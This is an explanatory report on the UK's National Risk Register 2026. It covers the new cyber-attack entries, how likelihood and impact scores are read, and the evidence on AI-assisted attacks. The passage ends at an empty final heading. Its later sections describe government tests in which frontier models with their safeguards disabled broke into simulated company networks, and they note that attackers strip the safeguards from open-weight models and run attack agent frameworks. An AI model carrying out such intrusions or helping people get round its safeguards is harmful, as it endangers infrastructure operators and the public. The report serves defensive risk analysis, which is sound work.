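# The UK National Risk Register 2026 and its warning about AI-assisted cyber attacks on critical infrastructure

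## What the National Risk Register is and what changed in July 2026

The National Risk Register is the UK government's public assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. It covers natural hazards such as floods and pandemics, accidents such as a failure of the power grid, and malicious acts such as terrorism and cyber attacks, with an estimate of likelihood and harm for each. The Cabinet Office published the current edition on 14 July 2026. Its new entries include cyber attacks on water infrastructure, police systems and data infrastructure, and ministers linked these to the spread of artificial intelligence (AI).

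### The classified assessment behind the register

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. Darren Jones, the Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, told Parliament in a written statement that the register summarises all but the most sensitive risks (Hansard, *Written Statements*, 2026). The omissions probably cluster around war and hostile states, since the UK government mentions them under the heading of conflict and global instability in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The lack of an entry for some form of attack therefore doesn't mean that the government has ruled it out.

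The online edition of the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register* also sets a lower limit on severity, including only risks that would have a substantial impact on safety, security or critical systems at a national level. An attack that locks one small council out of its files may fall below that limit, even if such attacks are far more common than anything in the register.

The UK government plans for each risk in the classified assessment through a lead government department. Angela Eagle, a Cabinet Office minister, told MPs on 25 June 2026 that the assessment makes lead departments accountable across all risks (exchange reproduced in Westminster Brief's *National Resilience Planning*, 2026). Panels of specialists from industry, local bodies, charities and universities then challenge the assessments, and the UK government's Guide presents this as a protection against groupthink.

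When the House of Lords National Resilience Committee questioned Eagle on 16 July, its chair, Baroness Coussins, said several witnesses thought the system was strong on response and recovery but light on planning and preparedness. She asked whether the lead-department model needed to change. Eagle replied that the people who know a sector best should plan for its emergencies. Roger Hargreaves, who runs the Cabinet Office's civil contingencies secretariat, added that the government had already adjusted the model after Covid-19 by giving the Cabinet Office a share of the ownership. The exchange is in the committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), a transcript that the speakers had not yet had the chance to correct.

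The government writes the register for people who plan for emergencies in businesses, voluntary organisations and public bodies. Much of that planning is local. England has 38 Local Resilience Forums, which are local partnerships of emergency services, councils and health bodies, and each produces a community risk register suited to its geography. These registers draw on risk assessments that the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires the main responders to carry out from time to time, as the London Borough of Hillingdon's *multi agency community risk register* explains.

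National and local priorities can differ a good deal. The UK government's Guide reports that every community risk register ranks interruptions to the water supply as a high priority, but in its table of further priorities for each English forum, only the entries for Gloucestershire and Nottinghamshire name cyber security or cyber resilience. The table is illustrative, so a forum may well plan for cyber attacks even if its entry doesn't mention them. Readers who want to know whether their area has taken up the new national entries will have to check the local register.

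### A planning tool and not a forecast

The Cabinet Office's press release for the new edition, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), describes the register as a planning tool, not a prediction. Each entry sets out a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning the worst plausible version of a risk once assessors have excluded highly unlikely extremes. An entry on a cyber attack against a water company is therefore meant to test whether the company and its neighbours could cope with an event of that size. It gives no reason to think that such an attack is coming, or that a real one would be as bad. The likelihood scores estimate the chance of the severe scenario, not of cyber attacks in general.

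Planners can also use an entry even if they doubt the particular cause it describes. A hospital without water needs tankers and bottled water whether a burst main or malicious software cut off the supply. The government says it prepares for consequences that different risks share because it cannot predict perfectly how risks will unfold. The consequences in the new cyber entries overlap heavily with those in older entries on accidents and severe weather.

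Most of the register covers acute risks, which are discrete events, such as floods or attacks, that call for an emergency response. Chronic risks are continuous, long-term challenges that wear down security, the economy or daily life. The government counts AI among them, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. It assesses chronic risks by a different method in a companion document, *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which identifies 26 of them.

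AI therefore enters the register mainly through its effect on acute risks such as cyber attacks. The government seems to have tightened its rules on this. According to an official description of the January 2025 register in Parallel Parliament's *Climate Change*, policy makers were "encouraged to consider" how chronic risks affect their areas. The 2026 Guide says that risk owners "must" show, at every update, how chronic risks appear in acute events and make them worse. If departments follow that rule, the lead department for each cyber entry should hold some written evidence about AI, though the public may never see it.

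### The statement of 14 July and the questions that followed

Jones's Annual Resilience Statement fulfilled a promise to report to Parliament every year, which the government made when it published its resilience action plan in July 2025. His reasons for concern were weaknesses in global energy supply exposed by conflict in the Middle East and Russia's war in Ukraine, record temperatures across the UK in May and again in June, and outbreaks of avian influenza, Ebola and Andes hantavirus, all within months. He also wrote that AI brought large opportunities as it became more sophisticated and widespread, but also threats if criminals used it as a weapon, for instance to attack businesses and critical infrastructure online in new ways.

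In the register's warning, people use AI to carry out the attacks. IBTimes UK (2026) said in its headline that AI itself "could target" water supplies and police systems, but its article correctly described criminals and hostile actors using AI.

The statement is also less specific about cyber attacks than the coverage might suggest. Jones named none of the new entries. He said more about biological security, defence spending and a home defence exercise planned for 2027, and he announced a review of the Civil Contingencies Act and a public awareness campaign for later in the year.

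Jones made a written statement, which a minister places on the record without speaking in the chamber, so MPs had no occasion to question him. According to Hansard (2026), the Commons spent the early part of that day on health, a dispute over a cancelled Opposition debate and a trade agreement with Switzerland. The House was due to break for the summer two days later and return on 1 September, and MPs expected a new prime minister to take office in between.

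The nearest thing to parliamentary scrutiny came from the Lords committee on 16 July, when Baroness Northover asked how the government was changing its approach to cyber risk "enhanced by AI". She pointed out that the cyber security bill then before the Lords would not have covered Jaguar Land Rover or Marks & Spencer, which had both recently suffered damaging attacks, and suggested the legislation was already out of date.

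Eagle answered mostly about cyber attacks in general. She said the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on cyber security and helps manage serious incidents, had handled 200 nationally significant incidents in the past year, more than double the previous number. She put the cost at about £195,000 per business and £15 billion a year. Those sums must cover many more attacks than the 200, which would total only £39 million at £195,000 each. She gave no separate figures for attacks involving AI. She did say that the AI Security Institute, a government research body, was dealing with "the Anthropic AI threat". She presumably meant the hacking ability of models made by the American AI company Anthropic, but she did not elaborate and the peers did not press her.

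They asked instead whether advice is enough. Baroness Paul of Shepherd's Bush said that few firms had taken up Cyber Essentials, the government's certificate for basic protections such as firewalls and software updates, and asked who pays when an unprepared company needs public help. Lord Oates asked whether other large companies should run stress tests as banks do. Eagle said that for now the government preferred a voluntary approach outside the sectors it already regulates. Hargreaves called the extent of state involvement a policy question, but said that the government has more levers and clearer expectations in the regulated sectors. Nobody in this exchange asked about the new entries on water, police or data.

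### What the government added and removed

Critical national infrastructure means the systems and sites that essential services such as water, power, health care and finance depend on. The UK government added data centres only in 2024, putting them on the same footing as water, energy and the emergency services. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and chemical dosing, as distinct from the office IT that handles email and billing. In the new water entry, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, attackers get into a water company's operational technology and leave the company unable to see or control its own systems.

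The Cabinet Office counted seven new risks in its press release but named only five. The Guide names seven, but one of the five from the press release is not among them, so the two documents together name eight.

| New entry | Kind of event | In the UK government's Guide | In the Cabinet Office's press release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack on water infrastructure | Attack | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber attack on data infrastructure | Attack | Yes | Yes |
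| Cyber attack on police systems | Attack | No | Yes |
| Interference in the democratic process | Interference, including by foreign states | Yes | Yes |
| Digital resilience failure | Accident or system failure | Yes | Yes |
| Disruption of data infrastructure | Accident or system failure | Yes | No |
| Significant disruption of the criminal justice system | Strain on a public service | Yes | No |
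| Accidental damage to the National Gas Transmission Network | Accident | Yes | No |

The police entry exists, although the Guide does not include it. Infosecurity Magazine describes its contents, and in *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) the BCI, a professional body for people who plan for business disruption, lists it among the additions.

The totals favour the official count of seven new risks. The previous edition held 89 risks, according to BCI's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025), and the new one holds 95, made up of 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios. The government announced one removal, so seven additions would give 95 and eight would give 96. Officials may have treated one of the eight new entries as a revision of an older one, or merged two others without announcing it. Neither document settles the matter, so it is safer to cite the new entries by name than by number.

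The government removed one entry, on disruption to Russian gas supplies. Officials explained that the UK now relies less on Russian gas. The register still covers disruption to gas supply in general, so the removal is not a reason to drop gas shortages from a plan.

The government also changed an older entry, "Water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water", which covers loss of supply from causes other than cyber attacks. It raised the entry's impact score to the top of the scale after further analysis showed much worse effects on essential services than it had expected. This entry is easy to confuse with the new one on cyber attacks, which has different scores.

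Earlier editions of the register also mentioned cyber attacks on infrastructure and AI. The government first published a register in 2008, and the 2023 edition was the first that it based directly on the classified assessment. The Record, a cyber security news outlet, described scenarios in an earlier edition for cyber attacks on civil nuclear sites and fuel supply. In a foreword to the 2023 edition, the government listed AI among the technologies that bring risks as well as opportunities.

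The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025*, published in January 2025, introduced what officials call a dynamic process, in which they reassess risks more regularly. The 2026 additions came from that process and extend existing cyber scenarios to services that had no cyber entry of their own.

Officials' reasons for individual additions are more modest than the publicity around AI. The Guide attributes the water entry to lessons from reported cyber attacks on the water sector. It traces the digital resilience failure entry to the global IT outage of July 2024, which was caused by a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, not by an attacker. Only the press release presents the attacks on water, police and data together "amid" the rapid advance of AI, and "amid" does not mean that one led to the other.

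## How to read the likelihood and impact scores

Infosecurity Magazine reported that the new entry on a cyber attack against water infrastructure has a likelihood of 5–25% and a "moderate" impact. To produce such scores, officials first write a scenario, then estimate the chance that it will happen, score the harm it would do, and ask experts to challenge the result.

### From scenario to likelihood

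The department that owns a risk writes its reasonable worst-case scenario. The scenario should be challenging yet plausible and based on intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent, according to guidance for departments that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released as evidence. The aim is to stop officials from comparing the best case of one risk with the worst case of another.

The likelihood score is the chance that the scenario will happen at least once during a fixed period. For accidents and natural hazards, officials estimate it from data, modelling and expert analysis. For attacks, according to the Cabinet Office's January 2025 edition, they assess the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of the targets, and combine these judgements into one percentage. AI could change the attackers' capability, but the published score doesn't show the three parts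 separately. The score for an attack on a water company is the chance of one anywhere in the UK, so the chance for any single company is lower.

The likelihood score covers a period of two years for attacks and five years for everything else. The UK government says in its 2026 Guide that it uses the shorter period because malicious threats can change much more quickly. The same likelihood score therefore means a different chance per year for an attack than for a flood.

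| Score | Chance over the whole period | Wording on the intelligence analysts' scale | Chance per year, attack | Chance per year, accident or natural hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Remote chance | Under 0.1% | Under 0.04% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Remote chance | 0.1–0.5% | 0.04–0.2% |
| 3 | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0.5–2.5% | 0.2–1% |
| 4 | 5–25% | Highly unlikely | 2.5–13.4% | 1–5.6% |
| 5 | Over 25% | "Unlikely" up to "almost certain" | Over 13.4% | Over 5.6% |

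The yearly figures come from a short calculation that assumes the chance is the same every year. Call the yearly chance q. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − q, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − q)^n. The chance p of at least one event in n years is whatever remains, 1 − (1 − q)^n. Solving for q gives:

q = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

For an attack at the top of the 5–25% band, p is 0.25 and n is 2, so the yearly chance is 1 − √0.75, or about 13.4%. For an accident with the same score, n is 5, so the yearly chance is 1 − 0.75^(1/5), or about 5.6%. At the bottom of the band, the yearly chance is 2.5% for an attack and 1% for an accident. An attack is therefore about two and a half times as likely in a given year as an accident at the same point in the band.

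Readers can also convert a two-year score to a five-year one. If the yearly chance held steady, an attack scored at 5–25% over two years would have a 12–51% chance over five. Any attack with a two-year chance above about 11% would move into the top band if officials measured it over five years, as they do floods. The Cabinet Office says a common scale allows like-for-like comparison, but the comparison is fair only after the reader converts the periods to match. Otherwise, a company that weighs both kinds of risk in a five-year investment plan will give too little weight to attacks.

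The assumption of a steady yearly chance is weakest for the attacks themselves. If attackers are becoming more capable, the formula gives too high a figure for the first year and too low a figure for the second. Attacks can also cluster, because a war begins or because a method that works against one water company may work against others. Extending a two-year score to five years assumes that today's threat will stay the same through a period that officials chose not to assess, so the 12–51% range is useful for comparison but a poor forecast.

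The names of the likelihood bands can also mislead. In the Guide, the government labels the 5–25% band "High" when it discusses pandemics, but the intelligence analysts' scale calls the same band "highly unlikely". So BCI wrote that water infrastructure failure has a high likelihood, while Infosecurity Magazine gave "highly unlikely" for the cyber attack on water, although both entries are in the same band. "High" here means high for an event of this severity. The top band is also so wide that a scenario with a 30% chance and one with a 90% chance would both score 5, although the Cabinet Office says that all the risks it assesses are relatively unlikely.

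### What an impact score measures

Officials score the harm in a scenario on seven dimensions:

- human welfare, which includes deaths, casualties and the need for evacuation or shelter
- essential services, such as health care, water, energy and transport
- the economy
- the environment
- security, which includes the police, the armed forces, the borders and the criminal justice system
- public behaviour, including outrage
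- international relations and order

Each of the seven dimensions gets a score from 0 to 5 based on the scope, scale and duration of the harm, and officials reduce these scores to one. In 2025 the Cabinet Office wrote that officials combine the scores, and the 2026 Guide says the most severe consequences drive the result. Neither document gives a formula, but the Cabinet Office published example thresholds for three kinds of harm in 2025. The small overlaps in the casualty column are in the Cabinet Office's original table.

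| Score | Name | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | Limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | Moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | Significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 | Tens of billions |

Infosecurity Magazine reported that a "moderate" attack could mean up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds. Those figures match the row for a score of 3, which suggests that the thresholds haven't changed since 2025. The figures are the limits of a category, not an estimate of how many people would die in an attack on a water company.

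An attack could also reach "moderate" with few or no deaths if it did enough damage on another dimension. An attack on police systems might score 3 because of the harm to law enforcement, and one on data centres might score 3 because of the cost to business. The score doesn't distinguish between these kinds of harm, so planners who need to know which to prepare for have to read the text of the entry.

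### Expert review and uncertainty

Departments assess the likelihood and impact of the risks they own, using the method described in the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023). Expert review is the main check on departments' judgments about their own problems. The reviewers add missing information, point out uncertainty and help to resolve inconsistent scores. The published score doesn't show what the experts disputed.

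Officials also rate their confidence in each score. They consider the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis and outside events that could change the result. In the 2025 edition, they showed this uncertainty with lines extending from the dot on an entry's chart.

On the 2026 matrix, which plots likelihood against impact, the new entry on digital resilience failure is at 5–25% and "significant". Infosecurity Magazine reported wider ranges for it, with a likelihood from 1% to over 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic. The matrix scores are in the middle of those ranges, so the ranges are probably the uncertainty lines, extending one score either side of the dot. One score is a large margin, because each likelihood band starts at about five times the level of the band below. For an entry like this, a cautious planner would test arrangements against the next impact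 level up.

### Comparing the two water entries

The general entry on water infrastructure failure has a catastrophic impact score and a likelihood of 5–25%. The cyber attack on water has the same likelihood score but a moderate impact. Converted to annual figures, the likelihood is about 1–5.6% for the general failure and about 2.5–13.4% for the cyber attack. Based on the published scores, the attack is therefore more likely in any given year but much less harmful.

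Many organisations multiply likelihood by impact in their own risk registers. Doing that here would give 20 for the general failure and 12 for the attack, making the failure look less than twice as serious. But the thresholds for deaths rise about fivefold with each step, so two steps amount to a factor of about 25. Because the scores stand for ranges that widen so quickly, planners shouldn't multiply them.

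The gap between the two entries may also reflect how each was analysed more than any real difference in risk. In January 2025 officials rated general water failure "minor", the lowest of the five levels, and eighteen months later they rated it "catastrophic". On the scale for deaths, that is a move from at most 8 to more than 1,000. The rating rose because the analysis of the effects on essential services changed, since pipes and pumps can't have deteriorated that much in eighteen months. A successful cyber attack could interrupt the same services, so if officials haven't yet applied the new analysis to the cyber entry, its score may be too low.

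For a hospital, school or food manufacturer that depends on mains water, the catastrophic entry is therefore the safer guide to how large an outage to plan for. The cyber entry is more useful to the water company, which has to defend and restore its control systems.

The reference numbers changed between editions, so this comparison requires checking them as well as the scores. Water infrastructure failure was number 39 in 2025 and is number 38 in 2026. In 2025, number 38 was reservoir or dam collapse. A planner who read the new matrix with the old key would wrongly conclude that dam collapse was now among the gravest risks, alongside pandemics, and that water failure was only moderate.

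Local registers have their own numbers and labels. Food supply contamination is number 31 in the Staffordshire Resilience Forum's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), but it was number 40 in the 2025 national register. Staffordshire uses the national likelihood bands, but it calls the middle impact level "medium", while the national register calls it "moderate". In Staffordshire, "moderate" is one of four overall risk ratings.

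### One score for all cyber attacks

The scores reported for the water attack probably don't describe that attack alone. In the 2023 edition, officials scored cyber attacks on different sectors together, with a moderate impact and a likelihood of 5–25%, according to The Record's *UK explains likelihood of catastrophic cyberattacks*. The Cabinet Office's *Cyber* (2023), also from that edition, lists attacks on health and social care, telecommunications and transport under one number, 11. In 2025 the Cabinet Office said that it groups some of the most sensitive risks and plots each group at its average score.

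The 2026 matrix again uses one number, 11, for cyber attacks, and still places them at "moderate" impact and 5–25% likelihood. Infosecurity Magazine reported those scores for the water, police and data attacks. The simplest explanation is that all three entries carry the group average.

If so, a planner can't tell from the public register whether an attack on water is more likely than one on the police, or which of them would do more harm. The group could even include a catastrophic attack. The Record described the 2023 scenario for electricity, in which a cyber attack causes the total failure of the national transmission system. Officials rated that failure catastrophic in its own entry, but the attack that would cause it came under the group's moderate score.

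An average also hides changes in individual scores. Suppose eight cyber entries each have an impact score of 3 and officials add a ninth with a score of 5. The average rises only to 3.2, and the group stays in the same cell. Officials rewrote the scenarios for attacks on health care and transport in January 2025 and added the new attacks in 2026, but the group has not moved since 2023. The individual scores may have stayed the same, or they may have changed without shifting the average enough to move the group.

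Because the scale rises so steeply, averaging a group's scores also tends to understate the harm if one member is much worse than the others. On deaths alone, an attack that would kill 20 people scores 2 and one that would kill 600 scores 4. Their average score is 3, but their average death toll is 310, which belongs at level 4.

Separate assessments exist behind the public version. The National Police Chiefs' Council's *Supplementary Written evidence* to the Lords committee, dated 27 April 2026, lists the attack on police systems as risk R98 in the classified assessment and notes that it was not yet public. Local Resilience Forums use the classified assessment, so a police force or council could ask through its forum whether the individual score differs from the published one, but a small business or household has no such route.

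The government's argument for grouping is reasonable because each likelihood score partly reflects a judgement of how vulnerable the targets are, and a ranking by sector could help attackers choose among them. The case for hiding the impact scores is weaker. Officials already say publicly that losing the water supply could be catastrophic, so an attacker would learn little from seeing the same word beside a cyber attack.

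### Criticism of the method and the government's replies

Covid-19 exposed the danger of planning around a single scenario. Before 2023, the register's pandemic scenario was an influenza-like illness. Reviewing the 2023 edition in Rowe's *UK risk register digest*, Robert Hall, a former executive director of Resilience First, argued that officials had chosen this scenario because it was reasonable for the NHS to plan for. He added that government bias and policy assumptions affect any decision about what is "reasonable".

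The UK Covid-19 Inquiry reached a similar view in its first report, in July 2024. It recommended that the government stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range of scenarios, the combined effects of different risks, and the effects on vulnerable people.

The Cabinet Office offered a partial defence in the 2025 edition, writing that any new airborne disease would share features with influenza, so plans for the two would overlap considerably. It also said it had built lessons from Covid-19 into the method, including the use of multiple and varied scenarios. In a separate document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), the government called the pandemic "a painful lesson" in failing to recognise or plan for risks.

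The public register shows only a modest change. Officials mark extra scenarios with letters, as they do for coastal, river and surface water flooding. In 2026 five risks have lettered versions, which add eight scenarios to the five basic ones. That matches the eight "linked scenarios" in the official total, so "linked" probably means versions of one risk rather than a chain of failures. The 2025 matrix had the same number of lettered versions. Pandemics still have a single position on the matrix, as do all cyber attacks together. Some entries describe variations without scoring them, and the classified assessment may contain more. A water company that wants a second cyber scenario, perhaps a less severe but more likely one, will have to write its own.

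In response to the Inquiry's point about vulnerable people, the government says it has set up an expert panel, shared new guidance with emergency planners and built mapping tools that show where residents may need more help. Under the 2025 method, officials gathered written information about vulnerable people alongside the seven scores, so two water outages could have the same impact score even if one cut off far more people on home dialysis.

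Linked failures are harder to fit into the method. Hall complained that the 2023 edition used the word "cascading" only twice, although one failure often causes another. The police chiefs told the Lords committee that a spike in demand could strain a force even if the original emergency did not affect it directly, because other services fall back on the police. Two moderate events could be much worse together, and the matrix has no place for the combination.

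The register still scores each risk separately, and the government has addressed how risks combine mostly through advice and description. It used the 2025 power failure in Spain and Portugal to revise its entry on a national outage, and the Guide describes how water, sewage, fuel and communications would fail in turn. It also usefully asks companies to consider how their plans would work if power and water failed at the same time.

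Hall also thought two years was too short a period for assessing attacks and proposed at least ten years for every risk. The government had extended the period to five years in 2023, but only for non-malicious risks. It now examines longer-term threats in a separate analysis of chronic risks, for which it considers conventional probability estimates less effective. A ten-year percentage for cyber attacks would be little more than a guess, but a two-year score is little help to a water company buying control equipment that will last for decades.

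The objection about secrecy has had the most mixed response. Hall credited the 2023 edition with giving much more detail than its predecessor, covering 89 risks compared with 38 on the 2020 matrix, but regretted that the entries on military attacks had no scores. The government now describes its approach as "transparent by default", but officials removed the chart from the entry on malicious drones in the 2025 edition and have still not published the separate scores for cyber attacks.

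## How to judge what AI adds to the threat

The register's scores can't show how much AI adds to the threat. The chance of an attack could triple from 7% to 21% and stay in the same likelihood band, and all cyber attacks share one position on the matrix. Readers therefore have to weigh the government's claims about AI against evidence from outside the register.

### What the government claims

The UK government says in its Guide that AI can automate the launch of a cyber attack, make attacks faster and more efficient, and lower the barrier to entry. In each case a person uses AI to attack, so planners shouldn't take literally the IBTimes UK headline that AI itself "could target" water and police systems.

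Ministers have sometimes gone further than the Guide. In the Cabinet Office press release, Jones said that AI offers "new ways" for criminals to carry out attacks. In an April speech, the security minister said that AI was finding flaws in critical systems faster than any human team could patch them (UK government, 2026). The evidence that attacks are becoming faster and cheaper is much stronger than the evidence that new kinds of attack are emerging.

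As a chronic risk, AI has no entry of its own, and its effects should appear inside the entries for acute risks, which it can make worse in two ways. It can raise the likelihood of an attack by giving attackers better tools or exposing more flaws in their targets. It can also raise the impact, if attackers can do more damage once they are inside or hit many targets at once. Four questions help to sort any claim about AI and cyber attacks:

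- Does AI help attackers find weaknesses?
- Does it help them exploit those weaknesses to get into a network?
- Does it allow more people to mount serious attacks?
- Does it help them cause physical effects through operational technology?

The first three questions are mainly about likelihood and the fourth about impact. A good answer to one is not evidence for the answer to another, although press coverage often treats it that way.

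### Finding weaknesses

The best-known evidence concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic revealed in April 2026. According to the UK government speech, it found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't know about. Some were critical flaws that human experts and automated tools had missed for more than two decades.

The number of flaws is a poor measure of danger, because many are hard to exploit or sit in systems that an attacker can't reach. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

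Defenders can use the same ability. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the UK and four other countries, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. Software makers then issued patches at record rates, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). But a patch protects only the organisations that install it. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A water company that let an AI agent change its control systems unsupervised might cut off the supply by mistake, whereas an attacker loses little from a failed attempt.

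The NCSC is more concerned about old flaws than undiscovered ones. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said at the launch of its Annual Review in November that attackers can now discover and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a scale that was once unimaginable, according to *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (O'Sullivan, 2026). This warning is more useful to most organisations because they can find out which of their systems are unpatched, whereas they can't do much about a flaw that nobody has reported.

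### Breaking into networks

The strongest evidence on exploitation comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. In April 2026 Mythos became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI cautioned, The Record reported, that its test environments were easier to compromise than real systems, with no security team, monitoring or risk of detection.

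AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no route planted for the models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't apply to the versions the public can use.

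KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, with a twelfth ending early because of a technical fault. A successful run typically cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Constantin (2026) put that time in the headline of *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, although it was not typical.

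Twelve successes in twelve runs are good evidence of how the model performs on this one network. If its true success rate there were below about 78%, it would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding all twelve times (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The runs are much weaker evidence of how the model would perform on other networks, and a water company or police force needs to know how it would perform on its own.

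The range was also easier than a real target. Nobody was watching the network or responding to attacks, so AISI couldn't tell whether a model would escape detection, keep its access or do harm in a live system. The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, although the models had no login details. AISI nonetheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling".

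The NCSC warned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks. It was most concerned about those that fall short of Cyber Essentials or the Cyber Assessment Framework, its fuller standard for organisations that run essential services. It thought defenders could probably detect such attacks, but detection only helps if someone on duty can act on the alert.

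### Widening the pool of attackers

A successful run costs $168, which would stop very few attackers. The remaining barriers are skill and access to a capable model. Safeguards on public models restrict access, but users can remove them from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. KBY Technologies, drawing on AISI's work, reported that open models trail the best by four to six months, and that the NCSC therefore expects them to gain comparable hacking ability during 2027.

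Some attackers already use weaker models in this way. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes the NCSC's findings on software frameworks that let AI agents carry out attacks. Security professionals built the frameworks to test defences, and attackers now run them with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. The NCSC named Artex as the most prominent framework, and reports link it to a compromise of the European Commission.

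The low price of tools doesn't show who is using them against critical infrastructure, but the NCSC has published a useful starting figure. On 17 June 2026, Horne said at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, that the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and the organisations that support it. The NCSC believed that state actors were behind about 75% of them.

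The figure covers a year, or about four incidents a week, though press accounts disagree on the period. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, published by the lecture's host, RUSI, and The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026) both gave the year to May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK Critical Infrastructure, NCSC Warns* (2026) gave the exact months, June 2025 to May 2026. Computer Weekly gave January to May 2026, which would mean more than nine incidents a week, but the same article also refers to "the past year".

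About 150 of the incidents had links to states and about 50 did not. States already had skilled hackers before the new models arrived, so if AI were bringing many newcomers to attacks on infrastructure, the number of incidents without state links should grow. No later breakdown is available, so the claim that AI has widened the pool of people attacking infrastructure is plausible but unproven.

### Causing physical effects

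The public evidence is weakest on operational technology. Neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy tests whether a model can manipulate pumps, valves or chemical dosing. Despite its name, Zero Energy simulates the IT network of a fictional firm that produces sensitive commercial research. A claim that AI can cut off or poison a water supply needs evidence of success against control systems, not just an office network.

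This step may be harder to automate. A guest commentary for RUSI argued that if attackers and defenders have comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage will shift to areas where people can still add something beyond AI, including operations with physical effects. Control systems differ from site to site, and an attacker who wants a particular result has to understand the equipment as well as the software.

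States have shown that they are willing to attack critical infrastructure. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) described the agency's case study of a December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid, which the UK and the EU blamed on Centre 16 of Russia's security service, the FSB. The NCSC said that 500,000 people could have lost power if the attack had succeeded. Constantin attributed no part of it to AI, but AI could help such a group with the earlier stages while its engineers carried out the physical ones. Incidents of this kind, including the 2026 attacks on US water systems, are a better guide to physical effects than tests on office networks.

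Attackers can also do serious harm without touching a control system. Jaguar Land Rover reported about £196 million in direct costs from a cyber attack in 2025, and the NCSC said the attack contributed to the UK economy growing only 0.1% that quarter. A water company that loses its billing, staff and customer records may still supply clean water, but it will struggle to tell people that the water is clean.

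### The forecast for 2028 and the autumn's attacks

In its Annual Review, published on 3 November 2026, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028. Ransomware locks an organisation's files until it pays. The NCSC also thought it highly likely that China, Russia and other states would routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028. It considered China the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure, as The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) also reported.

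Headlines left out the uncertainty. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) used "will" in the headline but "likely" in the summary beneath it. The headline of the NCSC's *Cyber chief* announcement also described the UK as "facing" the attacks, without mentioning probability.

On the intelligence analysts' scale, "highly likely" means a chance of roughly 80–90%. That forecast and the register's 5–25% for an attack on water describe different events. A gang that used AI-assisted ransomware against one hospital would fulfil the forecast, even if the hospital recovered in a day. The register's figure is for a severe scenario with national consequences. A planner who applied 80–90% to the water scenario would greatly overstate the risk.

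According to O'Sullivan, the NCSC expected attackers mainly to speed up existing techniques rather than hand whole attacks to autonomous systems. Four weeks later, AISI showed that models could carry out a whole intrusion on a simulated network. The forecast could still prove right, because criminals may prefer to direct their own attacks, but the idea that AI models can't run an attack themselves is no longer a good reason to expect it. In an earlier assessment, covering the period to 2027, the NCSC had cautioned that "technical surprise is likely".

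The evidence from real attacks also changed during the autumn. On 22 September Martin wrote that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record number of patches. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in attacks that used AI since September, with incidents in several sectors. According to Newsweek, the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October.

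The dates of the two warnings are consistent, but British and American agencies share information and may have been describing some of the same activity. AI-assisted attacks can also increase while the total number of attacks stays about the same, if gangs that already attacked companies switch to AI tools.

### The case that AI has changed little

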